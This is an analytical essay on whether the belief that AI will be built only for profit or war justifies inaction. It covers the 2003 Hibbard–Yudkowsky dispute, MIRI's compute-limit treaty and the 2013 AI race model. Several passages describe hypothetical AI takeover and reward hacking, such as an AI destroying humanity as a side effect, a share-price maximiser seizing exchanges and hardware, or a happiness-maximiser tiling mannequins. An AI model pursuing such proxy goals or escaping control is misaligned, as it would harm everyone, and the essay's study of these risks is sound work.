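# The argument that AI will be built only for profit or war, and whether it justifies doing nothing

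## The claim and the steps of the argument

Since at least the early 1990s, people have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will serve profit or war and little else. They reason that advanced AI is expensive, so it will be developed by corporations seeking returns or governments seeking military power, and the machines will do what those organisations want. Some also conclude that work on making AI good for humanity as a whole is wasted effort. Versions of the argument have since appeared in debates about military robots and, more recently, in hearings on how to regulate chatbots.

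### Friendly AI, alignment and default outcomes

This work was known for some years as Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design document for the nonprofit Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. Yudkowsky wanted a mind that would treat a request from its programmers exactly as it would treat the same request from anyone else, so friendliness in this sense does not mean obedience. His model for such a mind was Martin Luther King.

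The term "Friendly AI" has dropped out of use. Kaj Sotala, who had defended the idea in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007), added a notice in 2022 saying that nobody uses the term any more. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, which in the narrow sense means that an AI pursues the goals its designers intend, and in the broad sense that it pursues goals that are good for people generally. A weapon that reliably hits its owner's chosen targets is aligned only in the narrow sense, so someone who expects armies to build AI can also expect narrow alignment to succeed completely.

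A default outcome is what would happen if nobody made a special effort to change it. For advocates of Friendly AI, the default was an unfriendly superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). According to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a reference entry from the LessWrong forum, a superintelligence will generally turn out unfriendly, and it could destroy humanity without any hostility, as a side effect of doing something else. Sotala compared this to people who burn down a forest to put up luxury housing but have nothing against the animals. Nobody wants this outcome, including the people who built the AI. In the argument about profit and war, the default is instead an AI that works as ordered, and the problem is what it is ordered to do.

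### Early statements

The Canadian science-fiction novelist Robert J. Sawyer gave an early version of the argument in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991, revised 1994). He was answering readers who supposed that AI researchers followed the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories. Those rules forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and they rank obedience second and self-preservation last. Sawyer replied that no working computer or robot had even the rudiments of such laws, and that he did not expect any to get them.

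Part of Sawyer's case was that AI was arriving gradually, so somebody would have to announce when safeguards became necessary, and he asked who would get to decide. Asimov had imagined intelligent machines arriving complete, which would let their makers impose one set of constraints on all of them. Sawyer gave the example of Eliza, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Nothing in its logic kept it from reopening a user's old mental wounds, yet it seemed too primitive to need rules.

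The rest of his case was about motive. AI development is a business, he wrote, and businesses are "notoriously uninterested in fundamental safeguards". He cited the tobacco, car and nuclear industries. None had said at the outset that such safeguards were necessary, all had resisted safeguards from outside, and none had accepted an absolute rule against harming people. The military paid for a large share of AI and robotics research, and he argued that its whole purpose was to find ways of harming the people on the other side, so a general law against harm would defeat the point of the spending. Sawyer predicted only that nobody would adopt a universal rule of Asimov's kind. He did not call safety work pointless, and his industrial examples are evidence that companies resist outside rules, not that they always succeed.

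Sawyer came back to the subject in *Robot Ethics* (2007), an editorial for the journal *Science*, which opens with an American drone dropping a bomb on two people who appeared to be planting explosives in Iraq. South Korea's commerce ministry had set up a Robot Ethics Charter that year, and European and Japanese bodies were working on guidelines, but the United States had nothing comparable. Sawyer suggested that this might be because so many American robots were military machines meant to harm people. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, published by the Brookings Institution, argues that military funders want the opposite of what each of Asimov's three laws requires. They want robots that can kill, that will not take orders from just any human, and that do not care about their own existence.

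In December 2009, the World of Weird Things post *so much for the three laws of robotics…* used this reasoning against the Singularity Institute. It starts from the premise that software exists to perform a specific task and that somebody has to pay for it. It names DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as the funder that could afford to start developing real AI. DARPA was then involved in IBM's brain-modelling projects and in implants for controlling machines by thought. According to the post, the Pentagon wanted systems that could sort the flood of data from a battlefield, and had no reason to spend decades and a vast budget on "a digital version of Gandhi". A Friendly AI would need billions of dollars and a large staff, and would have no evident use. The post concludes that the first AIs to tackle real problems would be unfriendly by design, with efficient harm as their goal. It says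 almost nothing about companies; the commercial half of the argument comes from Sawyer.

The worry that AI will be built only for profit or war was a stock one by the time people were writing FAQs about AI. Sotala and Tom McCabe had compiled a list of such questions, and Sotala posted a selection from it in reply to *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, a forum thread in which others were planning a new FAQ. As far as he could recall, somebody had really asked every question on the list. The 37 he posted included whether the US government, Google or some other organisation with billions of dollars would get to strong AI first; how to keep an AI from becoming a tool of whichever group built it; whether power-hungry organisations would race to the technology and dominate the world before anyone had time to make it Friendly; and whether a Friendly AI might help only the rich or some other elite.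 Sotala gave no counts, so we can't tell from the list how common each worry was. He admitted that he and McCabe had never managed to write very good answers.

### The four steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. With the gaps filled in, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The motive premise: those able to build advanced AI will be corporations seeking profit or states seeking military power.
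2. The transfer premise: an AI will end up with, or simply serve, the goals of whoever builds it.
3. The inevitability premise: no researcher, public movement or law can change who builds AI or what they build it for.
4. The step to inaction: therefore there is no point in trying.

People who accept one of these premises quite often reject the next. For example, someone can accept the motive premise but not the transfer premise. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a future of very concentrated corporate control, in which one to five companies each run a few of their smartest AIs in a million copies, so the values of about ten minds determine almost everything. But he said that nobody currently decides what values those minds have, because alignment remains unsolved. If he is right, a greedy company might build AIs with values nobody chose instead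 of AIs that share its greed. Part of the transfer premise could still hold, since a builder who cannot instil goals in a system may still be able to use a limited system for its own ends.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, accepts something close to the motive and transfer premises but rejects inevitability. Brennan, Kak and West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, write that today's AI "isn't just being used by us, it's being used on us", and that the push to put it everywhere gives its owners power beyond their wealth. The same document, the institute's *2025 Landscape Report* (AI Now Institute, 2025), warns in its executive summary against accepting the industry's present course as "inevitable", and sets out strategies that organisers, policymakers and the public could use to change it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard took a similar position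 two decades earlier, looking to a public movement to force regulation on companies and governments.

Sotala's 2007 article describes two of the mechanisms behind the inevitability premise. One is replaceability, the idea that refusing a job changes nothing because someone else will do it. Sotala wrote that if researchers who know the risks refuse to press ahead, the investors will hire others who know less. The other is competition. A company or nation whose AI only gives advice must wait for humans to decide, and it will lose to a rival that lets its AI act, so sooner or later somebody will remove the restriction. Sotala took both as reasons to start early, because a culture of caution among researchers takes decades to grow.

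Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech with a long record of defence funding, accepted that autonomous weapons were coming and still tried to make them less harmful. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he judged the use of lethal force by autonomous machines to be inevitable, "perhaps unless outlawed by international law". He doubted that anyone could enforce such a law, and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Armies wanted the machines for reach, speed and fewer casualties of their own, and some, such as the Phalanx gun on naval ships, were already in service. Arkin therefore worked on robots that would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. His laboratory built a prototype "ethical governor", software that suppresses or changes a lethal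 action the rules forbid, and tested it in simulation only. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), slides for a defence-industry meeting, he told scientists and engineers not to run from the ethical issues their work raises. He also preferred a moratorium to a ban, so his acceptance of inevitability had limits. The outcome he hoped for, a less murderous weapon, was much more modest than an AI that benefits everyone.

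The step from inevitability to inaction requires two separate claims, that nobody can stop AI and that nobody can shape it. In 2001, Yudkowsky accepted only the first. He observed that proposals to give up AI always say that "we" must do so, and that if humanity had that much unity it could more easily end world hunger. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computing power would keep growing, and AI would come within reach of states outside the ban, then factions, then a lone hacker in a basement. He also did not believe that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. Yet he was sure that researchers could affect what sort of AI arrived, and he recommended "selective support", which means picking the technology you prefer and speeding it up. This policy can do some good without its supporters first winning a political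 majority.

### Forecast, inevitability and advice

In conversation, people making this argument tend to shift between a forecast of what is likely (for example, that profit and military advantage will govern most uses of AI), a claim that no effort can change the outcome, and advice about what to do. Suppose someone puts the chance of a bad outcome at 90 per cent. A campaign might lower that chance to 60 per cent or leave it unchanged, so the forecast alone is not enough to decide whether the campaign is worth joining. Philosophers discuss the move from "it will happen" to "nothing I do matters" under the name of fatalism.

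Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the inevitability of AI was one of three beliefs that industry witnesses kept invoking and senators took up. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can obtain the algorithms and send software anywhere. That is a fair reason to think nobody can recall the AI that exists, but it is little evidence of who will build the next system or for what purpose. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the proposal to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Taken literally, his remark is a forecast, but as chair of the subcommittee he was one of the people whose actions could have made it false. Leach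 also notices a tension in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as unstoppable but also so delicate that heavy regulation might stall it.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable may even help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The claim is plausible wherever competitors speed up in response to each other, but it rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

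People who see AI's course as inevitable can still disagree about what to do. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinism in both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the Singularity Institute, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The institute expects catastrophe unless governments build a global "off-switch", so it calls for drastic intervention, while Andreessen favors standing aside because he trusts markets and technology to bring prosperity. Yet in 2001 the institute published Yudkowsky's argument that a worldwide halt was impossible. Many claims of inevitability, including Arkin's, also contain an "unless", which makes them conditional forecasts that leave room for action.

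### What would count as evidence

Each step predicts something that one can look for in actual cases.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive premise | Leading developers that began with other aims turn to investors or military customers to keep up | A leading developer sticks to another aim when doing so costs it money or contracts |
| Transfer premise | AI systems do what the paying organisation wants, including at the expense of users or the public | Systems pursue goals their builders did not choose, or serve people whose interests conflict with the builders' |
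| Inevitability premise | After a refusal, law or campaign, the same technology goes into the same use on much the same terms | A refusal, law or campaign makes a lasting change in who builds a system or what they use it for |
| Step to inaction | Efforts achieve nothing worth their cost, or make matters worse | Efforts improve the outcome even while profit and military power remain the motives |

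A statement of noble purpose is weak evidence of motive until the purpose conflicts with revenue. What funders ask for is better evidence. Arkin's 2014 slides list the military's reasons for wanting robots, and he remarks that reducing ethical violations was not yet among them. A refusal supports the claim that suppliers are replaceable if the customer finds another the following week on identical terms, but only partly if the replacement arrives two years later, charges more and keeps some of the original restrictions.

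The same case can support the premise about motives and weaken the step from that premise to inaction. If a company adopts a safety method because customers will pay for it, the company is acting for profit, and that motive is also why the research behind the method did some good.

The inevitability premise is that *no* researcher, movement or law can make a difference, so a single lasting exception refutes it as worded. Its defenders can weaken it to "hardly ever" or "never when the stakes are highest", but those versions are harder to test. Testing them requires a run of cases, including some in which a government or a company badly wanted what others were trying to withhold. Even then, when people did make an effort, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The best substitute is to compare countries, or the years before and after a decision, much as Sawyer contrasted South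 Korea's charter with the lack of one in the United States.

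## The 2003 dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky

For three weeks in May 2003, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about who would control advanced AI, on mailing lists for people who expected it to arrive. Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, thought corporations and governments would build AI for profit and power unless the public stopped them. Yudkowsky thought anyone who tried this with a really powerful AI would lose control of it, but neither man thought people should do nothing.

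### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard released his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute) on 9 May 2003. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had written that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to get Friendliness right. If Congress tried to regulate AI, he expected the rules to be "completely unworkable". Hibbard called this view a fundamental error because the researchers would not be the ones deciding.

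Hibbard accepted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would want AI to serve everybody. But he thought wealthy organisations would acquire those ideas, because researchers would publish them, sell them or work for hire. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop. Whoever paid for the computer would choose the AI's reinforcement values, the things it learns to seek or avoid. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He expected the dangerous systems to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

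He also thought that a government might seize the research. In a follow-up, *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he recalled George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the US government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it. But Hibbard added that researchers had since published a great deal of work on cryptography, and that the government had more or less given up trying to suppress it.

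Hibbard's remedy was "a strong public movement driving government regulation", with an agency to monitor AI projects and enforce the rules. He compared this to the laws on dangerous cars, household chemicals and pollution, which also restrain powerful organisations. He also complained that the institute's guidelines never defined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a company could follow them exactly and still build an AI that served only the company. He therefore accepted the motive and transfer premises almost exactly as stated above, but rejected the inevitability premise. Contrary to the usual conclusion, he argued that people had to organise because the default was so bad.

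### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem was "people doing it by accident".

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the difficulty of giving a powerful mind any goal at all. A company that wants an AI to make it rich has to get the AI to understand "make us rich" as its directors intend, and to keep to that meaning as it becomes more intelligent. A company that could do this could also give the AI goals that represent all of humanity, since Yudkowsky thought that choosing fair goals was much the easier part. A company that could not do it might still produce a powerful AI by using enormous amounts of computing power without understanding the result. That AI "would not hear what they thought they had said", and it would destroy its makers along with everybody else. On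 this view, people who fight over which values to give an AI are competing for the chance to cause their own deaths.

This is an argument against the transfer premise. Greedy builders do not get a greedy machine, because they don't know how to put their greed into it. Yudkowsky's fear rested on a trend he had described in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He argued that more computing power makes it easier to create AI, but does not obviously make it easier to create Friendly AI, which depends on understanding. As computers improve, people with less and less skill can therefore build something they cannot control.

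As for builders who do understand what they are doing, Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of learning the art would use it for something "so small and mean". He thought such a person would also understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, and would find a way to cooperate. He added that his institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price. This argument about capable builders is the weakest part of his reply, because clever people have often worked on selfish projects, and in a large company the people who understand a method may not be the ones who decide how to use it.

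He had little hope for regulation either. He thought no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. On enforcing Friendliness against someone who opposed it, he wrote, "No way. Not a chance."

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and said he disagreed with all of them. Hibbard answered them one at a time on 11 May.

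| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology | He never said "short-term"; an intelligent system understands the long-term effects of what it does |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has roughly the same theory and class of AI | Power depends on computing and on efficient algorithms, and nobody will keep the essential algorithms secret from powerful organisations |
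| No AI improves itself rapidly or arrives "first"; everyone's AI improves at about the same rate | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses how to train young AIs and how AI will evolve |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | They already regulate nuclear power; it won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe |
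| Officials can understand which features of an AI matter to society, and the conflict of interest over those features matters more than the builders' competence | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

Hibbard was right that he had never called AI morality easy. His comparison with nuclear power is weaker, because a nuclear inspector knows which physical quantities to measure, and in 2003 nobody had a test for an AI's goals. But it also gave him an example of public influence, since Americans who doubted nuclear safety had stopped the building of new plants through democratic politics. He conceded that a political movement could not guarantee safe AI, but wrote that without one "unsafe AI is a sure thing".

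Yudkowsky had said that he worried only about AIs capable of rapid self-improvement. If powerful organisations owned programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics". He therefore had no major disagreement with Hibbard's analysis of that kind of AI.

### Goertzel's diagnosis

On 23 May Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own project, Novamente, suggested that the two sides were picturing different events. Some people expected a fast takeoff, in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes all others before society can react. Goertzel called this a "hard" takeoff and thought it would require a radical insight into AI design and a lucky path of self-improvement. Others expected AI to arrive gradually, leaving time for regulation and careful peer review. Most of what the institute said applied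 to the fast case, while Hibbard was exploring the gradual one. Goertzel expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

In his message of 26 May, Hibbard quotes the diagnosis and largely accepts it. He thought that the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before the singularity, when machine intelligence rises very quickly to very high levels. His reasons were that no current research was making progress on connecting words to sensory experience, such as the word "horse" to how a horse looks, sounds and smells, and that a new mind, like a human one, would need long experience before it could use its intelligence well. He also doubted that anyone in a rich and open society could hide the first intelligent machines for long.

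Hibbard admitted that regulation would come too late to matter if he was wrong about how fast AI would develop. If he was right, the public would have time to become alarmed, and politicians would not leave AI unregulated. They could either prohibit it, which he thought technically impossible, or regulate it. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.

Three years later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked how the institute would get others to use its design. He asked whether it intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, who except a government would enforce the design. If takeoff is fast, the first project determines the outcome and needs nobody's permission, but if it is gradual, a design that only its inventors adopt has very little effect. Yudkowsky's main answer in 2001 had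 been to persuade other projects, which is harder when those projects have different goals.

The argument about speed went on for years. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length in 2008. Goertzel argued against the institute in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He summarised its case as the claim that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff, and would then probably not have values that kept humans around. He thought this reasoning made sense if you accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

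Goertzel's diagnosis explains only part of the dispute. A slow takeoff gives officials time to write a rule, but they still need to know what it should require.

### The draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard wrote one in his reply of 29 May, after first admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

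Hibbard's proposal covered any machine that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. He guessed that N should be about 10^15. He wanted a limit low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a human but high enough to exclude ordinary computing. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions. Every machine covered would have to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the machine would learn to produce more of what that program recognised.

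He offered two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. Chips with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would detect when they had been linked into a large cluster and stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government might also forbid open sales of such chips. Police would look for illegal projects through computer purchases and informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Under the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams and convinced them that the design complied.

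Hibbard listed what might make the plan fail, including cheap new hardware and a design that reached human-level intelligence on only 10^11 operations per second. But the plan was a specific rule with a threshold and a means of enforcement, and it met at least the first half of the challenge.

Yudkowsky criticized the goal of rewarding an AI for signs of human happiness. He replied that the AI could satisfy this rule with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" wearing happy faces. He argued that it would seem to work until it had the power to replace people, so no inspector would see the failure coming. He took the draft as proof of his general point about legislators, writing on 29 May that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He thought faith in democracy would make officials too sure of themselves to survive the problem.

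Hibbard answered on 30 May that no intelligent machine would be so stupid. He said it would build a model of the world in which happiness went with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, much as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. On Congress, he said readers would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute.

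They returned to the point in 2006, in an exchange that Hibbard reproduced in his message of 15 June. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling human, but he questioned whether it would put them in different categories. Its training data might include human smiles as positive examples and dogs, cats and boats as negative ones. Those examples fit the rule "count anything smile-shaped" as well as they fit "count human smiles", and extra intelligence does not determine which rule the machine has learned. Hibbard replied that humans agree on what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. Yudkowsky could then raise the same problem about what the machine would count as agreement.

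By then Hibbard no longer wanted to fix in advance how a machine would recognize happiness, and preferred a machine that kept learning to recognize it. Yudkowsky had also changed his mind, and could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, apart perhaps from a standard piece of mathematics. That weakens his 2001 case for leaving the problem to the best researchers, since he was one of the few people working on it full-time and had not yet found a method he would stand by.

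### "My true rejection"

The commercial half of the argument reappeared on LessWrong in *My true rejection*, a post from about mid-2011, judging by the news events mentioned in the discussion. Its anonymous author was explaining why he or she would not donate to the Singularity Institute. The author reasoned that if it is possible to build an AI that works out what all of humanity wants, it must be far easier to build one that maximises something simple, such as IBM's share price. Some company would therefore be able to build a share-price maximiser long before anyone finished a Friendly AI. The author thought that its executives might even break the law by holding back, which overstates the matter, since company law generally gives directors a good deal of discretion.

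One commenter answered that such a machine would do IBM no good. It would be less likely to invent brilliant products than to hack the stock exchange, make the share price depend on a number in its own memory, and then turn the universe into computer hardware to store a larger number. IBM would have to solve the Friendly AI problem and then change "a couple of lines of code" to get an AI that raised the share price in a way its chief executive would approve of. Another comment compared this to writing a program that generates web services for a company's database. Writing that program takes the same effort for 500 procedures as for 5,000, and likewise the hard part of alignment is getting an AI to serve anyone at all.

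This is Yudkowsky's 2003 argument with a company's name in it, and it does answer the claim that selfish AI is easy. But the author of the post had replies that are difficult to dismiss. Companies often damage their own long-term interests for short-term profit, so they might not listen to a warning that the project was suicidal. The author had once worked for a firm whose medical software, according to an epidemiological study, raised child mortality, and the programmers had joked about it. Safety features also take extra work. Web browsers ignored agreed standards for years, although everyone knew what the standards were, because commercial pressure rewarded other things. (Yudkowsky's guess in 2001 was that Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming hours that the rest of the AI needed.)

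The author's best point is that an AI that carries out somebody's real wishes could still harm other people. If researchers learn how to build one, a company could tell it to carry out its shareholders' wishes. That would not be suicide for the shareholders, but "it might be hell for the people whose interests aren't taken into account". A commenter had suggested that even an AI devoted to IBM's chief executive would be a net win for humanity, since a world of plenty would have enough for everyone. That depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge, which was Hibbard's original worry. So selfish builders have a reason to want alignment in the narrow sense, but researchers who give it to them remove one danger without settling whom the AI serves.

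The post is a case for action, though it is easy to mistake for a case for inaction. Its author wanted people to track dangerous projects and lobby to have them defunded, and declined to fund one organisation because it worked only on design.

### Both positions in late 2026

Hibbard was mostly right about who would own AI. Companies own the largest systems, and a five-billion-dollar computer no longer sounds extravagant. In 2005 he named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government as the institute's likely competitors. Google did become a leading developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also lead the field, did not yet exist, and no defence department has built a rival to their models. Hibbard was also right that companies would run systems that hold personal conversations with huge numbers of people. He was less accurate about how the profit motive would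 be built into those systems. Developers decide what a chatbot is for with profit in mind, but they generally do not train it to maximise their profits. They train it to follow instructions, solve problems and give answers that people rate highly, and then they sell access to it.

Progress has so far been closer to Hibbard's picture than to a fast takeoff. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations each by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Many competitors improved their models in public view over several years, which gave governments time to react, and some have passed laws. But Hibbard's reason for expecting slow progress has not held up well, since language models got a long way by learning mostly from text. The record so far also doesn't rule out the much faster phase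 that Yudkowsky predicted, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

Yudkowsky's case looks strongest on control. He feared that people would get to powerful AI through sheer computing power, without understanding what they had made, which fairly describes how developers produce today's models. Developers can train a model to behave well most of the time, and companies use alignment methods in products they sell, but they cannot write down a goal and verify that the model has it. However, companies have built imperfectly controlled AI and made a great deal of money from it without destroying themselves, which counts against the most drastic part of his prediction. Yudkowsky could answer that these systems are not yet the kind he meant. Hibbard was right that a capable machine would learn what people ordinarily mean by happiness, as any good chatbot does. That does not settle the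 argument about the mannequins, because a system can learn what people mean and still pursue whatever its training happened to reward.

The institute's view of regulation has changed the most. In November 2025 its staff published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would begin with the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level that those 30 or so models had already passed. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track chips from the factory, which is feasible because Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Twenty-two years earlier, Hibbard had proposed a limit on computing power, controls on chips, inspectors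 and a body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. That is almost exactly Hibbard's N, and about 25 times the speed of the supercomputing facility he gave in 2003 as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computer hardware, so Hibbard's limit on open sales would now apply to ordinary PCs. A machine running at N would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, while a cluster of 16 H100s could do it in two. Because any fixed threshold goes out of date as hardware improves, the treaty drafts let officials revise theirs.

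Hibbard's rule would have allowed very powerful AI as long as it had an approved goal. MIRI's treaty would stop its development whatever the goal, so nobody would have to inspect a design and judge its morality, which Yudkowsky had said officials could not do. MIRI also applies Yudkowsky's old argument about selfish builders to states. It reasons that no state gains from a superhuman machine that escapes its control, so even rivals who care only about themselves have a reason to agree. MIRI concedes that states currently lack the political will, but says several things might change this. One is a groundswell of popular support for AI regulation, which Hibbard had asked for in his first message.

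## How far competition forces developers to cut safety

MIRI's case for a treaty rests on all states' shared interest in avoiding a disaster, but rivals with that interest may still risk one. A developer who wants to be careful may hurry because a competitor is close behind. Several researchers have modeled this pressure mathematically.

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong compared a race to build AI with the race to build nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs over 19 years, between 1945 and 1964. If AI greatly sped up research, a state that was only months ahead might soon be many generations of technology ahead, and could safely disarm its nuclear rivals. The winner would get most of the benefit, while an accident would threaten everybody. States therefore had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to enforce. AI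 research needed only skilled people and computers, not rare materials, and a state that cheated in secret might become too strong to punish. (The first obstacle looks smaller now that the leading systems need huge clusters of specialised chips.)

### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

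In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The teams know the odds of disaster and accept them without malice, unlike Yudkowsky's selfish builders, who destroyed the world by accident.

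Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its choices are:

- to let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e);
- to undercut the leader, which is worth almost s − Δ.

A rival gains by undercutting the leader if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore maintain safety only up to its lead divided by enmity, or full safety if that number is 1 or more. The results for a lead of 0.2 are below.

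| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to the follower and losing 0.3, so it would undercut the leader. If the leader chose 0.4, winning and losing would each be worth 0.2 to the follower, so it would gain nothing by undercutting.

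Competition alone does not determine how dangerous the race is. Two teams with the same gap in ability can face an 80 per cent chance of disaster or none at all, depending on how much they mind losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A longer lead would also help. People who want one careful developer to get far ahead are relying on this, but every developer may think it is the careful one.

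### More teams and more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, ability matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk falls. When μ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions at all. In each case the authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. For an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

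| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, more information can increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it knows the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. If it learns that a rival is just behind, the cut looks much more worthwhile. In this model, having no information about capability is never the most dangerous condition. Which of the other two conditions is safer can vary. When both enmity and μ are low, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

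Extra teams usually add danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### What later models change

The 2013 model is very simple. Each team chooses once and cannot respond later, the team with the best score always wins, and each added unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. In the model, the losers do no harm, safety research makes no progress, and nobody can enforce an agreement.

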